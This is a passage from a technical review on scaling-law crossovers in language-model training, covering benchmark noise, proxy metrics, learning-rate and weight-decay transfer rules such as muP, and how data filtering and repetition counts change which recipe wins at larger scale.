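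The comparison should also use finished training runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the ranking of two recipes can change as it falls. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested how well the first 20% of training predicts which of two models will finish ahead. Predictions from a standard S-shaped curve were correct 64% of the time, and those from a trained neural network were correct 77% of the time.

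Viola found that the released 750-million-parameter models in the DataDecide data stop at about 41% of their planned tokens. A chart joining all the model sizes would place these unfinished runs between finished ones, and could show crossings that would not appear if every run were finished. This problem remains even though Magnusson and colleagues found that decisions based on partly trained models are equally good, because their finding concerns average accuracy over hundreds of pairs, while a claim about one crossover depends on two particular curves.

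Searching hundreds of pairs will also turn up some crossings by chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) addresses a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where models learn from rewards for correct answers. A model trained this way often beats its original version when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the original may catch up when both get many. The paper compares the two on the same problems and calculates an error band that covers every number of attempts at once, so a chance dip at one point doesn't count as a crossing.

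On 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters passed this test for a crossover and two with 7 billion did not. One of the 7-billion-parameter models led its original version by 3.7 points with one attempt and was level with it at 128 attempts, so the curves met, but the data didn't show that they crossed. A count of scaling-trend crossovers would need the same test, although its horizontal axis would be training compute rather than attempts.

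### Spread between models against noise within them

Benchmarks differ in how clearly they separate models, and developers can measure this before they rely on a ranking. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models of similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. If 25 models average 34% and range from 30% to 38%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across its last few checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is 8/0.5, or 16.

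Measuring how much scores vary between late checkpoints of one training run takes less compute than repeating the run. To test whether this can substitute for repeated runs, the team trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, ten differing in their starting values and ten in the order of their data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also showed more variation between late checkpoints, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. On ARC Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of one run spanned 1.7 points, enough to reverse many comparisons between similar datasets.

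The team then used the smaller DataDecide models, from 60 million to 750 million parameters, to predict rankings at 1 billion. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, but neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. This agrees with Magnusson and colleagues' observation that MMLU is predictable because its scores vary little between runs, and ARC Easy because its scores differ widely between datasets.

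The signal-to-noise ratio explains about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. True crossovers may explain some of the rest, since small-scale results will favor the wrong recipe even on a precise benchmark if the curves cross later. The best benchmarks for finding crossovers are therefore those with a high signal-to-noise ratio and low decision accuracy.

Heineman and colleagues also found ways to improve predictions without training larger models. Using only the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Many of the discarded subjects may have been poor tests. Earlier research had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy from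 68.9% to 71.3% on the combined score for 30 benchmarks.

Noise limits tests of extrapolation too. When the team predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters, the errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the model's score fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.65). If a prediction misses by less than the score fluctuates, we can't tell whether the formula was accurate or the prediction was close by chance.

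### Scoring the probability of the right answer

Accuracy misses much of what a small model has learned. Suppose a model trained on dataset A gives the right answer to a question a probability of 10%, a model trained on dataset B gives it 5%, and both give a wrong answer 30%. Both models score zero on the question, even though A's model is closer to getting it right. Averaging the probability of the right answer over all questions captures this difference.

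Magnusson and colleagues tried such averages as proxy metrics, small-scale measurements that stand in for accuracy at the target size. On five of the ten benchmarks, the raw probability of the right answer ranked datasets better than accuracy did at small sizes. Ranking by this probability gave a decision accuracy above 80% on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the target compute. It did the same on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, where the small models' accuracy had been too low to be useful.

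The advantage of raw probability over accuracy can disappear close to the target size. On some benchmarks, predictions based on raw probability barely improved with scale and sometimes got worse, and predictions based on accuracy tended to overtake them over the last tenfold increase in compute. A likely reason is that raw probability doesn't account for the wrong options. A dataset with a lot of text on a subject may raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but also raise that of a tempting wrong answer from 15% to 30%. The proxy improves, but the model still picks the wrong option. Once models are good enough for accuracy to separate them, accuracy measures what the developer cares about.

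On two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva MATH, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers did little to predict which large models would solve more problems. It did predict, with over 80% decision accuracy, which large models would assign the right answers a higher probability.

This distinction matters when reading the much better maths results in *Signal and Noise*. The paper uses bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer, divided by the length of its text in bytes. Its formula for decision accuracy applies this measure to both the small and the large models. The table shows its results for predicting the ranking at 1 billion parameters from models with 150 million.

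| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
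| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The rise from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH means that results from small models predicted which large models would assign higher probability to correct solutions, but not necessarily which would solve more problems.

The table also provides some of the best evidence on how often the curves cross. On HellaSwag, about a quarter of the pairs change order between the two sizes when measured by accuracy, but only about 14 of 300 do when measured by bits per byte. Most of the apparent reversals in accuracy therefore don't appear in the smoother measure. On PIQA, however, over a quarter of the pairs change order by either measure, and these results alone can't separate true crossovers from noise.

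Other papers, including *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), now use DataDecide to compare prediction methods. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) present the strongest proxy so far in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a small model worked solutions written by a much stronger one and check, at each position, whether the next token is among the small model's five most probable guesses. Common tokens count for more. With about one hundred-thousandth of the target compute, this score reached a decision accuracy above 85%. Matching that with benchmark accuracy took over a tenth of the target compute.

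That result suggests that models with just 4 million parameters already contain most of the information needed to rank the datasets at 1 billion. If so, a better metric can prevent many of the wrong predictions that small-scale accuracy produces, without a larger model. The 85% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues built 80 proxy metrics and picked the best after seeing how each one performed. A team with new datasets would have to choose its metric in advance, and no single metric was best in every setting.

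### Benchmarks that don't improve smoothly

Extrapolation is also difficult because many benchmarks have no simple curve to extend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an experiment by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were too noisy to follow, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

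The 39% figure describes how well a formula converts loss into a benchmark score. It is sometimes relevant to crossovers but does not measure them. Curves can cross even when both are perfectly smooth, and two irregular curves can keep the same order throughout if they have the same jumps and dips. Irregularity makes a crossover harder to predict, because the prediction is only as reliable as the two formulas used to extrapolate the curves.

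Whether a task looks predictable also depends on the experiment. The three researchers compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre's experiment and DataDecide. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's models but improved smoothly in the DataDecide models. One difference was that Gadre's version had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend, while Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses, showed a clearer one. The near-chance predictions on BoolQ may therefore be due as much to the range of models as to the benchmark.

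Even the choice of horizontal axis can change which dataset seems better. Researchers often plot benchmark scores against loss on a separate validation text. Lourie and colleagues did this for models trained on two public datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using scores on CoQA, a conversational question-answering benchmark. RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on computer code.

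The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both charts. A likely explanation is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it needs to be more capable overall to reach a given loss on code. Plotting scores against training compute avoids the problem, because compute doesn't depend on the validation text.

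## Crossovers caused by hyperparameter settings

Developers usually tune hyperparameters on a small model and use a rule to set them for a larger one, such as keeping the learning rate the same or halving it whenever the model's width doubles. Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. If the rule is wrong, the settings move further from their best values as the model grows. A recipe can then outperform another at the size where the team tuned it but do worse at the target size, even if its data and architecture are better.

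### How a wrong rule gets more expensive

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, model the loss near the best learning rate as a parabola:

L(ν) = L\* + ½H(ν − ν\*)²

Here ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, so increasing ν by 1 doubles the learning rate. At a given width, ν\* is the value of ν with the lowest loss, L\* is that loss, and H is how steeply the loss rises as ν moves away from ν\*.

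With the AdamW optimizer, the best learning rate for most of the network falls roughly as 1/width. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so doubling the width doubles the number of products. If the weights still shift by the same amount, in a direction that lines up with the inputs, the unit's output changes twice as much, and halving the learning rate cancels this increase.

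In an invented example, H is 0.01 and the best learning rate is exactly proportional to 1/width. One team finds the best rate at a width of 256 and uses it at every width. Another scales its rate correctly with width but always sets it to twice the best value.

| Width | Loss penalty, constant rate | Loss penalty, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 512 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,024 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
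| 4,096 | 0.080 | 0.005 |

The curves cross at 512, and the constant rate's penalty then grows with the square of the number of doublings. The penalties are small, but with a scaling exponent of 0.05, making up a penalty of 0.08 on a loss of 2.5 would take nearly twice the compute.

### A constant learning rate that looked fine

Xiao compared a constant learning rate with one of 2/width while trying to fix unstable training. The models had six layers and widths from 128 to 6,144. Each trained for 200,000 steps, or about 26 billion tokens, at a constant rate of 2/1024. Loss fell smoothly with compute until the width reached 3,072, at about 10^20 FLOPs, where it jumped above the trend. That model's loss had spiked early in training and then recovered.

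Xiao tried QK-norm, which normalizes the two quantities a model multiplies together to compute how much to attend to each earlier token. The spike disappeared and the larger models improved, but the learning rate was still wrong, which a team could easily have missed. Setting the learning rate to 2/width also cured the instability, without QK-norm. When both versions used QK-norm, the scaled rate still did better than the constant rate above a width of 1,024. At a width of 6,144, the constant rate was six times the rate given by 2/width.

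The small models showed no sign of this, even though the two learning rates differed by a factor of eight at a width of 128. One possible reason is that every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the smallest had enough training to make up for a poor learning rate. It trained on about 22,000 tokens per parameter, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers.

### Maximal update parametrization and weight decay

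Maximal update parametrization (muP) is a set of rules meant to prevent such errors. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it by requiring that each layer's outputs, and their change at every training step, stay about the same size however wide the network becomes. With AdamW, this makes the learning rate of the hidden layers fall as 1/width. The embedding layer's learning rate stays constant because that layer only looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't add anything up. muP also reduces the last layer's starting weights and the attention scores. A developer can then tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use the same base value on a wide one. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models with published recipes have used variants of muP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites one of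 the main papers on it.

Xiao compared muP with the simpler 2/width rule, this time training every model on 20 tokens per parameter. The muP version kept weight decay constant, which Xiao took to be the muP paper's advice. A search at a width of 512 gave a learning rate of 0.0055 and a weight decay of 0.000566, which shrinks the weights by 0.0566% each step. The 2/width version set weight decay to 0.2/width, so it fell along with the learning rate as width grew. The muP version did better at small scale but worse at large scale.

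Xiao's explanation is that muP assumes a fixed number of training steps, whereas a wider model trains for longer at 20 tokens per parameter. A decay of 0.000566 halves what remains of any update about every 1,200 steps. If the batch size was the same as in the earlier experiment, training took roughly 5,400 steps at a width of 512 and would take 200,000 at 4,096. The wider model would lose most of what it learned from each update within 1% of the training run, unless later updates reinforced it. A decay of 0.2/width lengthens the halving time at a width of 4,096 to about 14,000 steps. This explanation is consistent with Xiao's measurements, in which constant decay kept the weights much smaller throughout training.

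Later experiments support lowering weight decay, but the right amount is unsettled. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that scaling weight decay as 1/width was close to the best choice for several optimizers at 20 tokens per parameter. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists this rule alongside two others from recent papers and notes that they conflict. With depth and tokens per parameter fixed, doubling the width halves weight decay under Qiu's rule and quarters it under the other two. The 2026 paper also cites experiments in which larger models did better with more weight decay, and notes that none of the three rules covers training that repeats its data.

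Kosson and colleagues found that muP's 1/width rule rests on an assumption, that updates line up with a layer's inputs, which holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the rate of change similar across widths, but only if muP's cuts to the learning rate don't also weaken the decay. In standard AdamW they do, because it multiplies weight decay by the learning rate. In their test with 20 billion training tokens, learning rates carried over well when the decay per step was the same at every width. The same choice failed for Xiao, probably because Xiao's larger models trained for longer.

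Kalra and Barkeshli compared muP with a version that uses a learning rate of 1/width for every layer, testing all 16 combinations of the four differences between them. Nearly all of muP's advantage came from the embedding layer. At a rate of 1/width, that layer learned too slowly and made training unstable. Xiao asked whether some other rule might beat 2/width. If Xiao applied 2/width to every layer, as the formula suggests, a rule that gives the embedding layer a higher rate may beat it.

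### A bundle of changes that stopped working

In Xiao's last case, width and depth grew together and every model again trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Xiao made three changes to a baseline:

- a gated activation function, GeGLU, with wider feed-forward layers
- four times as much weight decay
- gradient normalization, which divides each gradient by its typical size before AdamW uses it

In small models, the bundle lowered the loss and made it less sensitive to the learning rate. The baseline overtook it at 2–3 × 10^20 FLOPs, a much larger scale than in the other two cases. Extrapolation from smaller runs had predicted a crossover at more than ten times that compute.

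Xiao could not find the cause of the crossing. Gradient normalization might be harmful in large models, or it might need a different rule for the learning rate. The extra weight decay could also be the cause, given how constant decay behaved in the muP comparison. Xiao reports the effects of the individual changes only at small scale, so the crossing can't be attributed to any one of them. Xiao adds that even a fix that worked up to 10^21 FLOPs might fail at 10^22.

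### Very small learning rates for comparing datasets

Hyperparameters can also change which of two datasets performs better at a fixed model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* gives an example with the public dataset DCLM and a version of it filtered more strictly to remove repetitive documents. In a model with 125 million parameters, the original performed better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version performed better at a slightly higher one. A team that tested at the higher rate and trained its large model at a lower one could see the order reverse and wrongly attribute the change to scale.

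The paper tests how often this misleads developers, using more than 20,000 training runs. It compares 23 datasets, including mixtures of sources, well-known web collections, and versions with different filtering. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters and used the same settings for every dataset. The large ones had 774 million or 1 billion parameters, and the team tuned their learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each dataset, as developers would in a real run.

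At the usual learning rates for the small models (0.0003, or 0.001 for the smallest), the rank correlation between the small and large models' orderings of the datasets was below 0.75 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). When the small models' learning rate was below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three model families. At the usual rates, picking the highest-ranked dataset could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. Batch size and weight decay mattered much less.

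The explanation starts with a single training step of size η. The change in validation loss is approximately

Δ ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the direction that would improve the validation loss, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss works against the step. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 4. At η = 0.01 they lower the loss by 0.0096 and 0.0088, so the first is better. At η = 0.1 the figures are 0.06 and 0.07, and the second is better. The order changes at η = 0.05. With a small enough step, only a matters.

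That helps because model size hardly affects how the datasets rank by the alignment a. The team summed this alignment over the first 2,000 training steps and found a correlation above 0.98 between small and large models at small learning rates. The paper also proves, for a simplified kind of network, that a wide enough model with a small enough learning rate ranks two datasets the same way as an infinitely wide one.

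A model trained this way is a poor language model, and its ranking of datasets largely reflects how closely each one resembles the validation text. This favours the method in these tests, because the validation text came from the Pile, a public collection, and 10 of the 23 datasets were variants of it. Rankings on most benchmarks also improved, so resemblance probably doesn't explain everything. The paper recommends learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.000001. Its tests cover only models that see each document once.

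### How much tuning small models need

The data study avoids tuning its small models, whereas Lourie and colleagues tuned theirs far more than usual. They ran a random search over seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises). They checked the resulting scaling laws on models of up to 268 million parameters.

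The results improved gradually as the number of configurations per model size rose from 4 to 256. With 4, there was no apparent scaling law, and with 16, the results were still too erratic to fit one. With 64, a law emerged but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256, the law was accurate. Different ways of counting parameters made little difference by comparison.

Good hyperparameter settings are rarer in small models. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have a 73% chance of including at least one such configuration at the larger size but a 28% chance at the smaller size, where it takes 16 attempts to reach 73%.

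Even those configurations are only roughly right. At four to five characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 in the loss per token used elsewhere in this report, much more than the gap between most competing recipes. The percentages also depend on how widely the team searched, which for learning rates was from 0.00001 to 0.1.

Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, the number of independent directions in which the settings matter near their best values. This estimate fell towards one as models grew. After M random attempts, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), so quadrupling the number of attempts halves the distance when γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ is 1.

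A brief hyperparameter search can therefore produce a crossing that doesn't reflect the quality of the recipes. Suppose recipe A's best loss is 0.02 lower than recipe B's at every size, but A is harder to tune. The search leaves A 0.05 above its best loss in small models and 0.01 above it in large ones, while B is 0.01 above its best loss in both. B then leads by 0.02 at small scale and A by 0.02 at large scale. More random seeds would not reveal the problem, because every run would use the same poor settings. More tuning would reveal it, and tuning small models takes little compute. With the compute for one run with 1 billion parameters, a team can train about 1,000 models with 34 million parameters or 65,000 with 4 million.

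Large models can be easier to tune and still lose more from a wrong rule, because the penalty depends on both how steeply the loss rises and how far the setting is from its best value. In the invented example above, suppose H falls by 20% with every doubling of width. The constant rate is off by a factor of 2 at a width of 512 and a factor of 16 at 4,096, so its penalty still rises from 0.004 to 0.033. Greater tolerance helps with small, steady errors, such as those left by a good rule. Kalra and Barkeshli found that under muP, the loss added by errors in carrying the learning rate to wider models is a shrinking share of the reducible loss.

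### Would full tuning remove the crossings?

Searching for the best learning rate at every width would remove the crossover between Xiao's two learning-rate rules. Each rule is just a way of choosing one number, so the search would find the same value whichever rule it began with, and the two curves would become one. The curves in the muP comparison would also nearly merge, leaving only differences such as how the last layer is initialized.

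Crossings between datasets, architectures or optimizers can remain after full tuning, because the tuned curves can still have different exponents or irreducible losses. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers carefully and still found that the best one depended on the number of tokens per parameter. The crossover with Xiao's bundle could be due to the hyperparameter settings or the architecture, since the bundle changed both.

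Full tuning is a problematic standard because developers can't apply it to the run that matters, the final large-scale one. The loss they get on that run depends on both the recipe and its scaling rule. On this view, a recipe is bad if nobody can predict the settings it needs, even if it would be excellent with them.

In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, Muon's advantage over AdamW depended heavily on how hyperparameters were scaled with model width. With muP and weight decay scaled as 1/width, Muon needed about 1.4 times less compute than AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With constant settings, most of that advantage quickly disappeared. Scaling both the learning rate and weight decay as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, reduced Muon's gain to below 1.1 times at the largest size. Using the same scaling rule for two recipes can therefore determine which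 one performs better.

The practical view is the right one for choosing a recipe, provided each recipe has a rule developed for it. The tuned comparison is still useful after a crossing appears, because it shows whether to repair the rule or drop the recipe. A team can try doubling and halving the losing recipe's learning rate and weight decay at the largest size where it can repeat the training run. If the recipe regains its lead, the problem was the rule. Qiu and colleagues ran this check on their larger models and no change improved the results, which is good evidence that their rules were sound up to that size.

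Beyond that size, the team has to rely on the rule. muP covers width, but developers also change depth, batch size and training length as they scale up. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends muP to these changes and reports only a small penalty for taking learning rates from a model with 58 million parameters. But the best learning rate changed when training ran for more steps at the same batch size. A team that tunes on short runs therefore needs a separate rule for training length, and an error in that rule will grow as runs get longer.

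## Crossovers between training datasets

The ranking of two datasets can reverse as compute grows, even when the hyperparameters suit both. A common reason is that the best data are scarce, so a longer training run has to repeat them more times, and the model learns less from each repetition. A strict filter that keeps only the best documents does well in short runs, but a looser filter can overtake it in long runs because the extra documents, though weaker, are new to the model.

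Suppose the team from the earlier sections has a pool of 100 billion tokens. A strict filter keeps the best 10 billion and a loose one keeps 40 billion. The small test models train on 2 billion tokens, so they train on no document twice under either filter. The final model trains on 200 billion tokens, which takes 20 passes through the strict dataset and five through the loose one. The tests measure how good the documents are but not how much repeating them hurts the final model.

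### Filtering images and captions

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this crossover in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Developers often trained these models for 30 or 40 passes through the data, while language models were rarely trained for more than three or four.

In one study, researchers ranked 128 million image-caption pairs from the web by how well each caption fitted its image, then trained models on between 32 million and 640 million samples, counting repeats. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order was reversed. The researchers also tested the filter behind LAION, a popular public dataset, which keeps about 10% of the pairs. At 128 million samples, this filter beat unfiltered data by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over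 18 tasks. Unfiltered data did better beyond 450 million samples, by which point training on the filtered data had used each pair about 35 times.

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a scaling law whose exponent shrinks as data repeat. After k passes, the exponent b becomes

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of passes that halves it. The fitted exponents (ignoring their signs) were 0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and 0.10 for the pairs ranked between 30% and 40%. If τ were 4, the best tenth would have exponents of 0.18, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09 on its first five passes. By the fifth pass, it would be worth less than fresh pairs from the weaker group. The measured value of the best tenth did fall below that level after about four passes.

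The point at which unfiltered data overtake filtered data probably differs in other settings. A CLIP model learns by comparing pairs with one another, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. The researchers note that with a pool ten times larger, the reversal might come after many more passes.

### Matching the number of passes

The team in the example could fix its tests by shrinking the datasets in proportion to the training run. If it used 1% of each dataset, a test with 2 billion tokens would make 20 passes over one sample and five over the other, the same numbers as in the final run.

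Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested this idea on mixtures of web text and a small, high-quality collection. One collection was WikiText, about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia's best articles. They looked for the share of web text that gave the lowest loss on held-out articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a test with one-sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test repeated the articles far less than the full run would, so it overestimated how much of the mixture they should make up. Also cutting the collection to one-sixteenth of its size reduced the error to 0.10. With biomedical abstracts instead of Wikipedia articles, the same change reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15.

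Matching the number of passes helps most when a team can run tests at only one token count. With two token counts, a straight line fitted through the unmatched results at one-sixteenth and one-eighth of the tokens gave an error of 0.09 on WikiText. For the smallest model (30 million parameters), a single matched test did worse than an unmatched one. The method also assumes that the test model is as large as the final one, so it corrects only for a shorter run.

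### Looser filters win even without repetition

Scarcity isn't the only cause of these crossovers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar shift in language models that never repeated their data. The paper ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens. On Nemotron-CC, a large web collection, the best percentage to keep was

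F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOPs. On another collection, DCLM-RefinedWeb, it was 6 × 10^−3 × C^0.14. The two formulas start at nearly the same value and then separate.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |

The paper's scaling laws predict that, of the four shares tested, the top 30% will be best on Nemotron-CC at 10^23 FLOPs and the top 10% will be best on DCLM-RefinedWeb. Both predictions are extrapolations, since the laws were fitted to runs of at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The exponents are also rough because there were only four shares to compare.

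A team that picks its filter at one ten-thousandth of the target compute would keep only a tenth of the ideal amount of data if the exponent is 0.25, and a little over a quarter if it is 0.14. The exponent depends on the collection, so the team can't correct its choice using an exponent measured on someone else's data.

Model size seems to drive much of this shift. The formulas assume that model size and token count grow together. When the model stayed at 6.6 billion parameters and only the token count grew, the best share rose from 3% to 10% but didn't reach 30% at any budget below 10^24 FLOPs. The paper suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text, though it doesn't test this explanation directly.

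In practice, the need to repeat data would give developers another reason to use looser filters. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens, so a run of 15 trillion tokens, typical of recent large models, would have to go through it about 24 times.

### How many times to repeat a dataset

A developer who has chosen a scarce dataset must still decide how many times to repeat it. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, the source of the Wikipedia crossover described earlier, Wang and Kanamori measured how the best number of passes changes with model size. Each of their main datasets had 100 million tokens and supplied 80% of the training text, with fresh web text making up the rest. Eight passes therefore meant training on 1 billion tokens in total, and 16 passes meant 2 billion.

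On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of formal mathematics and code, 16 passes gave a lower loss than eight in the smallest of these three models and a higher loss in the other two.

| Parameters | Loss after 8 passes | Loss after 16 passes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.795 | 0.788 | 16, by 0.007 |
| 80 million | 0.762 | 0.866 | 8, by 0.104 |
| 520 million | 0.843 | 1.367 | 8, by 0.524 |

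The last row averages six pairs of runs, with the same random seed within each pair. Six more pairs with new seeds gave a gap of 0.509. The eight-pass run did better in all twelve pairs, with half the compute.

The evidence is weaker for smaller models. The lead of 0.007 at 50 million parameters is no larger than the run-to-run noise at 80 million, so 8 and 16 passes may have been tied. The Wikipedia result is a clearer reversal, because the early leader was ahead by 0.064 at 35 million parameters.

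Wang and Kanamori split every such reversal into two parts. Let m be the lead of 16 passes in the small model, and let δ(r) be the change in loss after r passes when the model grows. The lead of eight passes in the large model is then

[δ(16) − δ(8)] − m

Between 50 million and 80 million parameters, the loss after 16 passes rose by 0.078 and the loss after eight fell by 0.033, so eight passes gained 0.111 on 16. Sixteen passes had led by 0.007 at the smaller size, which leaves eight passes ahead by 0.104 at the larger one. This is only arithmetic, and it holds for any two recipes, but it shows that extra seeds at one small size can't predict a reversal, because they only improve the estimate of the lead at that size.

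To predict how the two losses will change, the researchers assume that repetition has a benefit and a cost:

L(N,r) = A(N) + N^η U(r) + N^(η+q) V(r)

Here N is the number of parameters and r is the number of passes. A(N) does not depend on r. U(r) falls as r increases because the model learns more, while V(r) rises because the model overfits the repeated text or repetition harms it in some other way. The exponent q is positive, so the harm from repetition grows faster with model size than the benefit does.

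Take two counts, a and b, with a smaller than b. The lead of the smaller count is

L(N,b) − L(N,a) = N^η (D N^q − C)

where C = U(a) − U(b) is the extra benefit of b, and D = V(b) − V(a) is its extra cost. Both are positive. As the model grows, D N^q − C can only increase. It can go from negative to positive once, at N = (C/D)^(1/q), and it can never go back. Under this model, the smaller count can overtake the larger one but never lose its lead again.

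The conclusion depends on q being positive. When the researchers fitted q without constraining its sign, it came out positive on all four of their datasets. The comparison between four and eight passes on Proof-Pile-2 also fits the model. The lead of eight passes over four shrank from 0.227 to 0.136 to 0.074 across the three sizes in the table, but four had not yet overtaken eight. The model is less reliable at predicting how far away a crossover is. A simple version, fitted to models with 35 million and 50 million parameters, correctly predicted that eight passes would be better at 80 million but wrongly predicted that four would be better at 520 million.

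Two larger sets of experiments, on PubMed medical papers and on court decisions from the Caselaw Access Project, show a steadier trend. The researchers compared the same seven counts, from 4 to 48, at every size.

| Parameters | Best count, PubMed | Best count, Caselaw |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 | 48 |
| 50 million | 32 | 32 |
| 80 million | 16 | 24 |
| 200 million | 12 | 12 |
| 520 million | 8 | 12 |

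These experiments used the same learning rate and weight decay at every model size. Stronger weight decay might let larger models train on more passes without harm, so tuning it could slow the trend. Changing the number of passes also changed the length of training and the amount of web text. A control experiment trained models with 50 million parameters on 4 billion tokens each. The loss was still much higher when the maths and code made up 80% of the text, in 32 passes (0.978), than when they made up 40%, in 16 passes (0.748). Longer training alone therefore can't explain the harm, but the control doesn't show how much came from repetition and how much from the changed mix of text.

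### When larger models prefer more passes

The best number of passes through a dataset can rise with model size if the amount of training data also grows. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested one to seven passes through each of four kinds of text: code, maths, Wikipedia and medical. When they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant, at a value above 100, the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. When they gave every model the same number of tokens, it fell with model size, as Wang and Kanamori also found.

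The two studies therefore agree once we account for how each scaled its data with model size. Wang and Kanamori kept the scarce dataset at 100 million tokens, so after eight passes their largest model had trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues gave larger models more scarce data as well as more web text. Developers usually can't get more of a scarce dataset when they train a larger model, but the result may still apply to them. At a fixed model size, the best number of passes hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied the amount of scarce data fourfold.

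If that holds at larger scales, a small model trained at the same ratio of tokens to parameters gives a cautious estimate, because a larger model should tolerate at least as many passes. The best number of passes depended much more on the kind of text than on model size. Maths did best with about five passes, and the other three kinds with fewer.

### Keeping three candidates

A team can use small experiments to make a shortlist to test at a larger size, rather than to pick a single winner. Wang and Kanamori did this for PubMed and Caselaw. They trained models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters on all seven counts, with three seeds each. At each size, they calculated how far each count's loss was above the best. For each count, they fitted a straight line to this gap against the logarithm of model size, extended it to the target size and treated negative predictions as zero. They repeated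 the calculation on resampled seeds, averaged the predictions and kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps.

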